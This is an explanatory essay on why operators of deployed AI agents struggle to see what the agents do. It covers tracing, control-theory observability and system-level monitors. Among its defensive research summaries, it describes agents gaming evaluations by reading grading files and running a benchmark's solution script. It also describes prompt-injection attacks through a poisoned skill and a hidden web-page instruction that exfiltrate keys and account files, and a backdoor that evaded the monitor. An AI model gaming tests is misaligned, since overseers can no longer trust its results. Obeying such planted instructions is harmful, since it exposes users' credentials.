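# Is the observability gap in deployed AI systems a temporary tooling problem or a structural limit?

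## What operators of deployed AI systems can see

The observability gap in deployed AI systems is the difference between what a system is doing and what its operator can find out about it. The operator is whoever runs the system and is responsible for it. That may be the developer of the underlying model, or a company such as a bank or an airline that has built a service on someone else's model. Observability is an engineering term for how well someone can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. Monitoring is narrower and means checking a running system for conditions that somebody chose in advance, such as a response that takes longer than two seconds.

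The gap matters more as companies let AI systems act as well as answer, because someone reading a chat may notice a wrong answer, but there may be no one to notice a wrong action. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that "action" tools, which edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools AI agents use between November 2024 and February 2026.

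### The parts of a deployed system

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. A company that deploys one, called the operator, adds instructions and tools. The operator's software sends the instructions to the model with every request. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a browser, a database search or a payment service. The model can call them by writing a command, and they return data. A user, which can be a customer, an employee or sometimes another program, starts the process.

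Behaviour depends on all of these parts. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to make its programming agent, Claude Code, less wordy by adding a length limit to its instructions. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that engineers later ran a wider set of tests while deleting lines from the instructions one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the limit four days after releasing it.

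An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the request, writes some reasoning, and then writes either a final answer or a command to a tool. If it writes a command, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model reads everything again. Chace (2026), in *We're flying blind on agents*, points out that every pass through the loop can introduce a new error, and that the errors can compound.

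The reasoning text, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes to reason before it answers or acts. Claude Code normally keeps it in the conversation so that the reasons for earlier steps are available to the model on later passes. How faithfully this text reflects what produced the action is disputed.

A trace is the ordered record of one task: model calls, tool calls, data read and results. *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026), an account by engineers who run agents in production, describes a working one. It comes from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source cloud software. Each model call, tool call and handover to another agent has an entry with a time and a cost. The second agent's entries are nested under the entry that started it, so a reader can follow the delegated work. Operators have such a record only if they have set up software to keep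 it.

### A bank's agent and its operator

Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that verifies new clients with agents that check identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks. Real systems of this kind exist, mostly in early form. Goldman Sachs has been building agents for this work on Claude, and its technology chief, Marco Argenti, told CNBC in February 2026 that the project was "in the early stages", according to OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic's AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, Argenti says the agents make many "micro decisions", such as whether a spouse's stake in a company calls for a separate check, based on a chain of thought rather than rules. The Swiss Incore Bank has tried out several cooperating agents for the same purpose, according to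 The Paypers' *Kyndryl, Incore Bank, Google Cloud pilot agentic AI KYC*. Capgemini research reported in FinTech Global's *AI agents move from pilot to workforce in bank compliance* found agents at scale in only 10% of financial institutions, while 59% of banks named client onboarding as a leading candidate for them.

Suppose a woman applies to open an account for her company. An invented but ordinary run might go like this:

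1. The software sends the model the bank's instructions and the application form.
2. The model calls a tool that reads the scanned passport. Name and date of birth match the form.
3. The model calls the company register, which lists the applicant and her husband as owners.
4. The agent passes the applicant's name to a second agent, whose job is to search the news for reports of fraud. One line comes back: adverse coverage found.
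5. The model writes a paragraph of reasoning, sets the risk rating to high and produces a letter of refusal.

The news story was about a different woman with the same name.

By default, the bank's staff can see the letter, whether the service was up, how long the run took, whether any component reported an error, and, once the invoice arrives, what it cost. They cannot see why the agent refused the client, beyond any reason given in the letter. Nor can they see which documents and articles the agents read, or that the refusal depended on a single line from the second agent. To find this out, a compliance officer would need a trace covering both agents, because the first agent's record contains only "adverse coverage found".

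Multi-agent systems can also fail when one agent leaves critical context out of a hand-over to another. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on multi-agent deployments, describes a failure of this kind that causes no error or timeout. The task completes with slightly worse output, and the operator notices three cycles later.

### Normal readings and a wrong decision

Every technical reading from the bank's run is normal. The tools responded, the run took its usual time and money, and the letter was well formed. These readings show only that the system ran. In Computer Weekly's *Why AI is forcing enterprises to rethink observability*, Jarrod Vawdrey of the software company Domino Data Lab says that traditional tools show whether a system is up and running, which "doesn't tell you much" once the system is making decisions.

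Mistaken identity is a realistic error for an agent to make. CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese news site's summary of an October 2026 report by the consultancy McKinsey, lists matching bad news to the right person among the tasks on which agents do worse. In the same report, repeated runs on the same input agreed between 72% and 100% of the time. At 72%, about one run in four came out differently, so the bank might refuse an applicant on Monday and accept her on Tuesday with identical readings on both days. These are a consultancy's figures, reported second-hand, so they should carry only modest weight.

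Some wrong outputs are much easier to catch than a mistaken refusal. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at Forrester, notes in American Banker that if an agent extracts a settlement amount, a program can compare it with the ledger. The program can't check a refusal this way, because the ledger doesn't record whether the agent should have refused.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analysed 22 incidents from eight weeks of running a personal-assistant agent on a small system. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks kept passing during most of the incidents. In one case, a logging bug put a web error page into a cache that the model used as source material. The model turned the error text into a fabricated industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), and the software delivered it to the user as a routine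 digest. The silent failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and roughly 70% of them came to light because a person read the output and noticed something wrong.

The 70% figure does not generalize to all AI systems, because Wu counted only incidents that had gone unnoticed for a while, and the system's owner and an AI assistant classified them without an independent check. The cases do show that a system can pass thousands of tests and still give a user a false report.

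Anthropic had a similar problem despite having far more staff and full access to its own model. On 26 March 2026 it shipped a change to Claude Code that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The agent kept editing and calling tools with less and less record of why, and users complained of forgetfulness and odd tool choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. The case also offers some evidence that better tools can help. In a later trial with the full code available, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not.

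It was the second such episode in a year. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three infrastructure bugs had lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). If an agent corrects most of its own mistakes, a test that scores only the final result can miss an increase in them.

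More metrics help if one of them measures what is failing. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey of seven ways agents fail in production, in which no standard metric detected more than two of the seven. In one of Pandey's cases, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows, so it did not reveal that output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5 over the same period.

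### NIST's six categories of monitoring

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of what operators try to monitor and where they struggle, under the number NIST AI 800-4. For this survey Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on workshops and on published papers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 from outside government, and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium, among them model developers, deployers, evaluators and academics. The acknowledgements thank about 200 external experts. (The appendix gives a total of "over 250" participants, but its three head counts add up to 216.)

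The reading list grew from 23 papers to 87 as the team followed citations and took suggestions from workshop attendees. Staff drafted categories from the first 23 papers, partly by asking three language models to sort the abstracts, and revised them after attendees criticised the draft. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. The final six categories each have a guiding question, and the right-hand column of the table below shows how they apply to the bank.

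| Category | NIST's question | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does the agent still tell genuine applicants from false ones? |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Is the service up, and how long does a check take? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Can a compliance officer understand a refusal? |
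| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Can an applicant hide instructions to the agent in a document? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Do the checks satisfy the law on client identification? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Does the agent refuse some groups of people more often than others? |

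Almost all of the bank's default readings are in the operational row. The refusal of the wrong woman belongs under functionality and human factors. Operational monitoring drew a smaller share of the comments and excerpts that Rao and colleagues collected, perhaps because ordinary tools already do much of it, but compliance also drew few and is far from solved. Human factors made up a larger share of what people raised in the workshops than of what the papers covered. Rao and colleagues recorded what practitioners find difficult, not how often monitoring fails. The literature they reviewed ends in June 2025, so it does not cover the agents of 2026.

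### Who expects the gap to close

Many practitioners and vendors treat the gap as a tooling problem. The engineers in the CNCF account use better traces, cost alerts and software that flags odd sessions for human review. Three others describe technical solutions that their own companies sell. In Computer Weekly, Arthur de Magalhaes of IBM calls for more powerful machine intelligence to keep AI systems healthy, and Jeff Champagne of the data company Cribl calls for visibility "across the entire stack". Jonathan Pelosi, head of financial services at Anthropic, told American Banker that every Claude output carries full source attribution, which creates an audit trail.

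Others hold that part of the gap is permanent. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) offers a proof that an exact monitor, one that blocks every forbidden sequence of actions and no permitted one, exists only if some program can always tell forbidden sequences from permitted ones. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also holds that monitoring "faces fundamental limits". According to *The Two Boundaries* (2026), a monitor is limited because it is separate from the system it observes and has only the information that system exposes.

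Srikumar and Nguyen believe the industry can build the missing infrastructure but isn't building it "fast enough" for the number and complexity of agents that companies are deploying. They expect it to arrive eventually, possibly only after a highly visible failure.

*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) calls the gap structural because existing tools record an agent's calls precisely, while the faults lie in the meaning of the text. A different kind of tool might repair that mismatch, so a writer who calls the gap structural may still think better tools could close it.

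## What observability means, and what would make the gap temporary or structural

Two people can disagree about whether the observability gap is structural and still want the same software built. We need an exact definition of "observable" to tell when they really disagree, and we can take one from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as aircraft and chemical reactors.

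### Kalman's definition

An engineer can measure some things about an aircraft directly, such as its altitude and speed, and has to work out the rest. In his 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, the engineer Rudolf Kalman set out when this is possible. He described a system by its state, the smallest collection of numbers needed to predict its behaviour. A system is completely observable if the sensor readings over some finite time determine all of those numbers exactly.

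There is a simple test for linear systems, in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the current values. Two equations describe such a system:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x is the list of n state variables and y is the sensor reading. The weights in the state matrix A turn one state into the next, and those in the sensor matrix C turn a state into a reading. The engineer knows A and C but not the starting state x(0). The first reading equals C x(0), the second CA x(0), the third CA² x(0), and so on. Every reading is therefore an equation in the same n unknowns, the variables in x(0).

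Stacking the rows C, CA, and so on up to CA to the power n−1 gives the observability matrix. Its rank is the number of independent equations the engineer has, meaning equations that can't be derived by combining the others. The system is observable exactly when the rank is n. Rutgers University's *Controllability and Observability* derives this test and explains why the stack can stop at n−1. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, the next power of A is a weighted sum of the lower ones, so readings after the nth add no new information.

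### Parked cars and a moving car

Suppose two cars are parked on a street, and x1 and x2 are their distances in metres from the corner. The cars don't move, so A is the identity matrix, which leaves every variable unchanged. One sensor measures the distance of the first car only, so C = [1 0]. Then CA is also [1 0], and the rank is 1 when it needs to be 2. If the first car is 5 metres from the corner, the sensor will read 5 every time, wherever the second car is, so no number of readings is enough to locate the second car.

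Now suppose there is a single moving car. Let x1 be its distance from the corner and x2 the metres it travels per step. The sensor is the same, but A is now [1 1; 0 1] (the semicolon separates the rows), because each new distance is the old distance plus the metres travelled. CA is [1 1], and the rank is 2. If the sensor shows 5 and then 8, the car travels 3 metres per step. We can work out the speed without measuring it directly because it affects the distance the sensor measures.

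| System | A | C | Readings | Rank | Is x2 known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parked cars, one sensor | [1 0; 0 1] | [1 0] | 5, 5, 5 | 1 | Never |
| One moving car, one sensor | [1 1; 0 1] | [1 0] | 5, 8, 11 | 2 | After two readings |
| Two parked cars, two sensors | [1 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] | 5 and 3, repeated | 2 | After one reading |

A second sensor solves the problem of the parked cars immediately, but a better-designed single sensor would not. For example, a sensor that showed the sum of the two distances would always read 8, whether the distances were 5 and 3 or 4 and 4. Kalman's theorems imply that no single sensor works when A is the identity matrix and there are two or more variables.

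Collecting more of the same data is a different remedy from collecting a new kind, and an operator can spend a lot of money on the wrong one. The bank in the earlier example could store response times and running costs for ten years without learning why its agent refused the applicant. A trace of the second agent would be a new kind of data, equivalent to adding a sensor. Waiting for more of the same data can work when the hidden fault affects something visible. Anthropic's caching bug was like the moving car in this respect, because it made Claude Code noticeably forgetful.

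Observability is a property of a system together with its sensors, so calling an AI system unobservable means little without saying which outputs the operator has. Gilbert (1963) defined an unobservable system as one with behaviour that "cannot be ascertained from measurement of the available outputs".

Active testing has a similar limit. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) proved that experiments on a linear system's inputs and outputs can identify only the part that responds to the inputs and affects the outputs. His example is a circuit with a matched inductor and capacitor. An applied voltage changes the inductor's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge equally, but the current into the circuit depends only on the voltage and the difference between flux and charge. If the circuit starts from rest, that difference stays at zero, so an engineer measuring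 at the terminals can't tell the circuit from a resistor. Kalman added that when systems have matrices that change over time, a stable system and an unstable one can respond identically to such tests.

Control engineers often settle for less than complete observability. The Rutgers text defines a system as detectable if its sensors reveal all of its unstable parts, which are roughly the parts where disturbances grow unless corrected. By analogy, the bank needs to know only enough about what happens inside the model to catch the faults that lead to wrong refusals.

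The analogy with AI is limited. Kalman's test assumes a linear system, exact readings and known matrices. A language model is not linear, and its operator often cannot see its weights, so the rank calculation does not carry over to the bank's agent. The test also gives only a yes or a no, and ignores how much work it takes to infer the state from the readings.

### How software engineers borrowed the word

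Software engineers were using the word "observability" by 2007. *Observability Matters, How DTrace Helped Twitter* (Leventhal and Gregg, 2007) describes how a team from Sun Microsystems investigated severe performance problems at Twitter, then a small startup. By 2013 Twitter had an Observability team, which it reported was collecting about 170 million individual metrics a minute, with an average of 47 charts per dashboard (Twitter, 2013). Its engineers used the word to mean having enough measurements, in searchable form, to find the cause of a fault, and did not mention control theory.

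Honeycomb, an influential company that sells observability software, says it took the word in 2016 from Wikipedia's entry on control systems, then spent a couple of years working out how Kalman's idea might apply to software. Honeycomb (2017) argued that engineers should automate the repair of familiar faults, which would leave people to deal mostly with new ones. It also argued that they should record as much context as possible, since nobody can predict what data a new kind of fault will call for. But one request can produce 50 to 100 events, so Honeycomb advised engineers to "sample heavily", which means keeping only some of them. The bank could then lose the record of the one refusal that a compliance officer wants to look into.

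Some engineers dislike borrowing the term from control theory. According to Packt's *Mastering Distributed Tracing*, Bryan Cantrill, co-creator of the diagnostic tool DTrace, argued in 2018 that the original definition is impractical for software because nobody can know the complete internal state of such complex systems. An essay excerpted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2019) objects to the current usage and suggests that engineers may want to keep the traditional meaning. Majors (2024), in *Is It Already Time To Version Observability?*, is tired of the debate and treats observability as a property of complex systems, like reliability or performance.

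If Cantrill is right, large software systems have always had an observability gap, and people run them anyway. An operator therefore needs to know whether the unobserved part includes harmful faults, not just whether a gap exists. Control engineers ask a similar question when they test for detectability.

### Monitoring, interpretability and explanation

Observability is easy to confuse with monitoring, and the bank's refusal helps show the difference. Monitoring could alert staff when the agent refuses more than, say, a fifth of applicants in a day, but one wrong refusal would not trigger that alert. The bank's system is observable, as far as this case goes, if a compliance officer can work out from the available outputs that the refusal depended on a news story about another woman, even if the officer had never thought of that fault before.

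Interpretability research examines a model's internal numerical states to learn what the model represents and computes. A researcher might look for signs that the model had treated the two women as one person. An explanation is what the officer tells the applicant. It has to be true and make sense to someone who has never seen a trace. The model can also produce a fluent explanation that is false.

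A model can be fully observable in Kalman's sense even when nobody can explain its behavior. A developer who runs a model on its own computers can record every number the model calculates, so it measures the model's state directly and has nothing left to infer. The developer may still not know why the model refused the applicant, because those billions of numbers don't come with an explanation of what they mean. More complete recording therefore cannot close the whole gap unless someone also learns to interpret the recordings.

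### An experiment with a hidden cause

*The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026) studied what happens when a person supervises an agent by looking only at its output. A coding agent built on Claude wrote scripts for Blender, a 3D graphics program. Each script had to produce a scene with a house, two or three trees and one or two cars. A human evaluator commented on the rendered picture and never saw the code. The agent started without any ready-made functions, and functions that passed validation went into a library for the next cycle of runs. A run succeeded fully only if every object was present and stood on the ground, nothing collided and the sizes were plausible.

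Three groups of ten runs had increasingly detailed instructions, from a general description of the scene to a named method for detecting collisions. All thirty runs failed on collisions.

The most detailed instructions told the agent to check for collisions with "all mesh objects in the scene". The ground is one of those objects, and a tree standing on the ground touches it. So the program rejected every position it tried, ran out of time and produced a picture with no trees or cars. The evaluator reported that objects were missing. The agent rewrote the placement code but left the house out of the checks, so the trees and cars appeared but overlapped with it. When the evaluator pointed out the overlap, the agent put every object back into the checks, including the ground, and the original failure returned.

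The evaluator's comments were accurate each time, but they did not help. As with the parked cars, several different mistakes in the code, or in the state of the running program, can produce the same picture. Wang and Wang argue that the difficulty grows with the number of steps between a fault and its visible effect.

Wang and Wang then added one line to the instructions, telling the agent to leave the ground out of the collision checks. In each of three new tests, the agent reached a successful scene within three cycles. They take this as strong support for their view that the bottleneck was what the evaluator could see, not the agent's programming ability.

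The extra line gave the agent the answer, so the result doesn't show that an evaluator with a better view would have found the answer and passed it on. In the group with the most detailed instructions, the mistake was arguably in the instructions, and the extra line corrected it. The comparison was also uneven, since the three failing groups stopped after two cycles and the corrected version had up to three. A more capable model might also have spotted the problem with the ground unaided, since the agent had written the code. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they used one task, one evaluator and one family of models, and they call the added line a diagnostic probe rather than a general solution.

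Wang and Wang propose intermediate layers between the finished picture and the full source code. These could be short summaries of what the program did, signals such as timeouts and repeated collisions, or pictures with debugging information drawn over them. They expect such layers to narrow the gap without eliminating it, but did not test them. In this case the message "placement timed out, collision with ground" would probably have been enough. They nevertheless call the gap "structural". It is structural under their rules, because the evaluator may look only at the picture, but someone who can change the rules can add a sensor.

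### When a gap is temporary and when it is structural

Part of the observability gap is temporary if someone could realistically build a tool that would let the operator establish the missing fact, at a bearable cost, wherever the operator needs it. Slow progress does not make a gap structural. If the bank has no trace of its second agent, that gap is temporary even if tracing takes five years to install.

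"Structural" can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence. A limit in principle is one that no tool can remove under the stated assumptions. With one sensor on the parked cars, no amount of computing power will find the second car. Only a proof can establish such a limit, and the proof applies only where its assumptions hold. If an operator can install another sensor, the proof is still valid but the limit no longer applies. Proofs about AI monitors, including those based on a monitor's inability to tell two behaviours apart, also need their assumptions checked.

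A limit of scale exists where tools could close the gap for one task, but the work required grows with the number or difficulty of tasks. Suppose a compliance officer needs 20 minutes to read the trace of one application. That is manageable for a single disputed refusal, but if the bank handles 3,000 applications a day, reading every trace takes 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts. A program that picks out the suspicious traces would reduce the number of people needed, provided it misses few of the bad ones. The limit can therefore ease or tighten, depending on whether the work of checking each task falls faster than the number of tasks grows.

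A limit of access exists when the people who need the evidence do not have it or are not allowed to read it. If the bank rents its model from a developer, the model's internal states are on the developer's computers. A breakthrough in interpretability would not help the bank unless the developer shared those states or ran the analysis for the bank. Contracts and laws can remove this kind of limit, but engineering alone usually can't.

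The same missing fact can fall under different limits for different people. The bank may be unable to find out whether the model confused the two women because it lacks access, while the developer may be limited by how much work it would take.

### Burrell and Humphreys on opacity

Scholars were classifying the causes of opacity years before companies deployed agents. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in machine-learning systems such as spam filters. The first comes from deliberate secrecy by companies or states, and the second from technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third comes from the mismatch between machine learning's mathematical optimisation over very many variables and the way people reason about meaning.

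Secrecy is a limit of access. Illiteracy fits none of the three limits very well. The bank can train or hire someone to read traces, so this cause looks temporary until there are more traces than trained people can read. The mismatch with human reasoning is the hardest to classify. Burrell showed that it differs from secrecy because publishing the code would not fix it, but that does not make it a limit in principle. If interpretability researchers learn to translate a model's internal states into terms that people understand, the limit becomes how much translation an operator has the resources to do.

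In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to a particular knower. A process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes knowing all of it impossible. A long computer simulation is an obvious candidate for essential opacity, because no human could follow all of its steps.

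Humphreys's definition is stricter than Kalman's in that it takes human limits into account. Under Kalman's definition, a system is observable if the readings determine its state, even if no one has the time or mental ability to calculate it. A fully recorded language model is observable in this sense but may still be essentially opaque to everyone who looks at the recording.

For an operator, however, essential opacity is less of a barrier than the term suggests. It depends on who is trying to understand the process, so a person with suitable software may be able to follow a process that no unaided person can, although they then have to trust the software. A process is essentially opaque when a person cannot know *all* its relevant elements, but the compliance officer does not need to know them all to see that the bank refused the wrong woman. Some philosophers go further and argue that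 people can have good reason to rely on a process that remains opaque to them.

### "Structural" in company and trade writing

Writers who call the gap structural may still expect a different tool to close it, as the Agent Delivery Engineering framework showed. In *ADE-PRF*, the paper behind that framework, Liu (2026) also uses the term "tooling gap" for the lack of any system for tracing how an agent's work got worse, and gives this as the main motivation. Liu then offers a tool that combines 20 signals into a score out of 100 and forecasts that score eight hours ahead.

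Liu's main result is that 99.65% of the forecasts came within 10 points of the later score. But this only compares forecasts of the score with its later values, so it can't show whether the agents' decisions were right. A margin of 10 points is also generous, because the score moved within a range of only about 39 points during the trial. Liu does describe a limit of scale, since people cannot practically review logs one by one when agents produce tens of thousands of interactions a day.

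The article in Computer Weekly reports analysts as saying that the problem is "not simply a tooling issue", though it does not use the word "structural". They point to changes in business systems, whose many interacting components make it harder to trace a fault to its cause. Most of the remedies in the article are tools, such as machine learning that searches operational data for anomalies. The research company Gartner expects 70% of enterprises with distributed data architectures to use data observability tools by 2027, up from 50% in 2025. One exception comes from Pejman Tabassomi of the software company Datadog, who says that data and responsibility are often split between teams and that many technology chiefs want to bring them together. If one team in the bank holds the traces and another has to answer for the refusals, the bank has an internal limit of access that another dashboard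 won't remove.

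## How far better recording can go

The bank could have found out why its agent refused the applicant if it had kept the right records. The news article, the second agent's reasoning and the line it sent back all passed through the bank's own software, but nobody saved them. The strongest argument for calling the observability gap a tooling problem is that much of what operators don't know is text their systems handled and then discarded. Programs that save this text already exist, and published tests have found that they slow agents only slightly. By the estimate below, a full record would cost this bank about half a cent per application.

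### Recording from inside the application

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting traces and other readings from software. It divides a trace into spans, each covering one piece of work. A span has a start time, an end time, a parent and labelled details, as Steinder and Franke explain in *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026).

When an application arrives, the bank's software opens a first span and gives the whole task an identifying number. Each later span names the one that started it, which produces the nesting in the CNCF engineers' trace. When the first agent hands work to the second, the software must pass the number along, or the second agent's work will look like an unrelated task. For the refused applicant, the finished trace might look like this:

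- Application received (41 seconds)
  - Tool call: read the passport
  - Tool call: search the company register
  - Second agent: search the news (12 seconds)
    - Model call: write a search query
    - Tool call: news search, one article returned
    - Model call: report "adverse coverage found"
  - Model call: set the risk rating to high and write the letter

If the spans include the text as well as the timings, a compliance officer can open the news search, read the article and notice that the woman in it is 20 years older than the applicant.

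*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an engineer can use a trace to find a fault. In a refund system, one agent approved a refund and labelled its explanation "reason", but the next program expected a "refund reason code". The refund service rejected the request, so the error appeared under the agent that had sent it. A warning about the mismatched label had appeared under the first agent a third of a second earlier. Both entries carried the same task number, so an engineer could connect them.

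Software from different vendors can share traces only if it uses the same names for the same things. In *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025) found no widely adopted naming conventions for agents, and little software that recorded behaviour such as planning. A project is adding conventions for generative AI to OpenTelemetry. Steinder and Franke rate the recording of agents' work as partly solved and expect the rest to need new engineering but no new theory, which would make this part of the gap temporary.

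### Recording at the operating system

When an agent runs a script, an application trace records the command but not what the script does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. An attacker has added an instruction to a citation-checking skill that tells the agent to run a certain script before reporting. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then carries out the normal check. The agent's trace contains one command, which finished successfully.

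The operating system can provide more detail. A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. Each of these requests is known as a system call. A log of these calls would include the script opening the private key and connecting to the server, even if the agent omitted or falsified these actions in its own account.

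System records capture the side effects of an agent's commands, which application traces miss, but unlike those traces they don't show the agent's apparent intent. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that an agent writing a data-analysis script and a hijacked agent writing a malicious one can look identical in these records, since both are processes writing to a file. They call this separation of intent from effects the semantic gap, and they built AgentSight to join the two kinds of record.

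AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. It copies the messages between agent and model where the encryption software handles them as readable text, and it collects system events from the agent and every process the agent starts. It links messages to events by tracing which process started which, by looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and by matching file names, web addresses and commands that appear in both. A second language model then evaluates whether the actions in the joined record fit the task.

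In one test, a coding agent had to download and build a program. The documentation led it to a web page with hidden instructions to send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the stated goal. In another test, AgentSight detected an agent repeating the same failing search. In a third, it recorded six coding agents at work and showed that they sometimes delayed each other by locking files.

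Zheng and colleagues, who built AgentSight, chose these three demonstrations. They do not report how many attacks the tool would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm. They ran three programming tasks, each three times with the tool and three times without it, and found slowdowns of 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%.

Joining the records solves the problem of the hidden script fairly well. However, AgentSight captures what the model wrote, which may not be what led to the action, so the word "intent" overstates what it records. It also infers links from timing and matching words, and these inferences could be wrong when several agents work on similar files at once. Finally, it records only what happens on the machine, so if another company runs the bank's news search, the bank's kernel will show only a connection to that company.

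### What AgentSpy detected

Bühler and colleagues tested detection more systematically with AgentSpy, which runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of every process. It checks for security problems with fixed rules instead of a second model. It raises an alert if a process reads credentials, changes files outside the agent's workspace, runs programs from untrusted places, gains extra privileges, or contacts a server not on an approved list.

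Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy on five attacks hidden in skills. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, 50 runs in all. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained one, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18 (78%). It raised no alerts in the other 32 runs. All four misses were of the same attack, and AgentSpy caught the other four attacks every time the agent carried them out. Because the test included only one example of each type of attack, the detection rate depends heavily on which five Bühler and colleagues chose.

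The missed attack was a backdoor. A script added an attacker's server to the list of places where the agent could later send its code. The agent never sent anything there during the test, and the list was inside its permitted workspace, so the change broke no rule. Bühler and colleagues note that a custom rule could catch it, although adding a server is normal in many tasks.

They also used AgentSpy to look at how agents reached correct answers. Three models each attempted 77 tasks three times. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three attempts passed every test. Two of the researchers read the system-level reports for these and, in 16 of them (18%), found activity unrelated to the task that the test results did not show. In six, all with the same model, the agent had read the files used to grade it. In two, also with that model, it had run the benchmark's own solution script instead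 of working out the answer.

AgentSpy's effect on speed is harder to measure. Bühler and colleagues compared ten monitored runs with ten unmonitored ones on each of 12 combinations of task and model, and found no statistically significant slowdown. In eight of the 12, the typical monitored run was faster, which can only be chance. But agents' running times vary so much that ten runs would reveal only a large effect, so the result means that any slowdown is smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. In one comparison, the median was 141 seconds with monitoring and 107 without, and even that difference was not significant.

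### What a full record would cost the bank

Suppose the bank's agents make 20 model calls per application. The first call contains 5,000 tokens of instructions and form (a token is a piece of text, about four characters long in English), and each step adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning and tool results. For simplicity, treat the two agents as one conversation. The model rereads everything on each call, so the total it reads is:

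20 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 480,000 tokens

Only about 45,000 tokens of this, including the final letter, are distinct text. A tool that saves every call in full therefore stores more than ten times as much as one that saves each piece of text once. For the system records, suppose each application produces 10,000 events of 500 bytes each. That is about 20 times as many events as AgentSight recorded in its test with the hidden web page. As before, the bank handles 3,000 applications a day.

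| What the bank records | Per application | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model call in full | 1.9 MB | 5.8 GB | 2.1 TB |
| Each piece of text once | 0.18 MB | 0.5 GB | 0.2 TB |
| System events | 5 MB | 15 GB | 5.5 TB |

Scanned passports don't add much, because the bank keeps them anyway and the trace can refer to them.

If the bank recorded every model call in full and all system events, it would generate about 7.6 TB of data a year. If it paid 50 cents per gigabyte to process and index the data and 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month to store it, indexing would cost about $3,800 a year and keeping a year's worth of records about $2,300. Together, that is roughly half a cent per application. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the model's input alone would cost 48 cents per application, more than 80 times as much as the recording.

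These prices are round assumptions, and the number of system events is a guess. If each application produced ten times as many events, the cost would rise to about four cents per run. Mann (2026), in *Your AI agents are generating data you can’t afford to monitor*, warns that the growth in agent data could overwhelm budgets. At half a cent per run, a company with a million runs a day would pay about $2 million a year, but this would still be a small fraction of what it spends on the model. Storage is therefore unlikely to be a lasting limit of scale. Having a person or another model read all the records would cost much more.

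### Sampling

Honeycomb's advice to keep only a sample of the records has a parallel in network engineering. Routers handle too many packets, the small units into which networks divide data, to save them all. Many instead keep flow records, which have one line per exchange between two machines, listing their addresses, the times and the amount of data, but not the contents. On busy links, a router may also examine only one packet in every hundred or thousand and estimate the totals from those.

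The bank could keep a short summary of every run and the full text of 1% of them, or 30 a day. This would work well for common faults. If 5% of applications went wrong, the sample would contain about 45 bad runs a month, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. But a fault that occurred once a day would take 100 days on average to appear in the sample. When the refused woman complained, there would be a 99% chance that the bank had thrown the article away. The summary would show only that a news search had returned one result.

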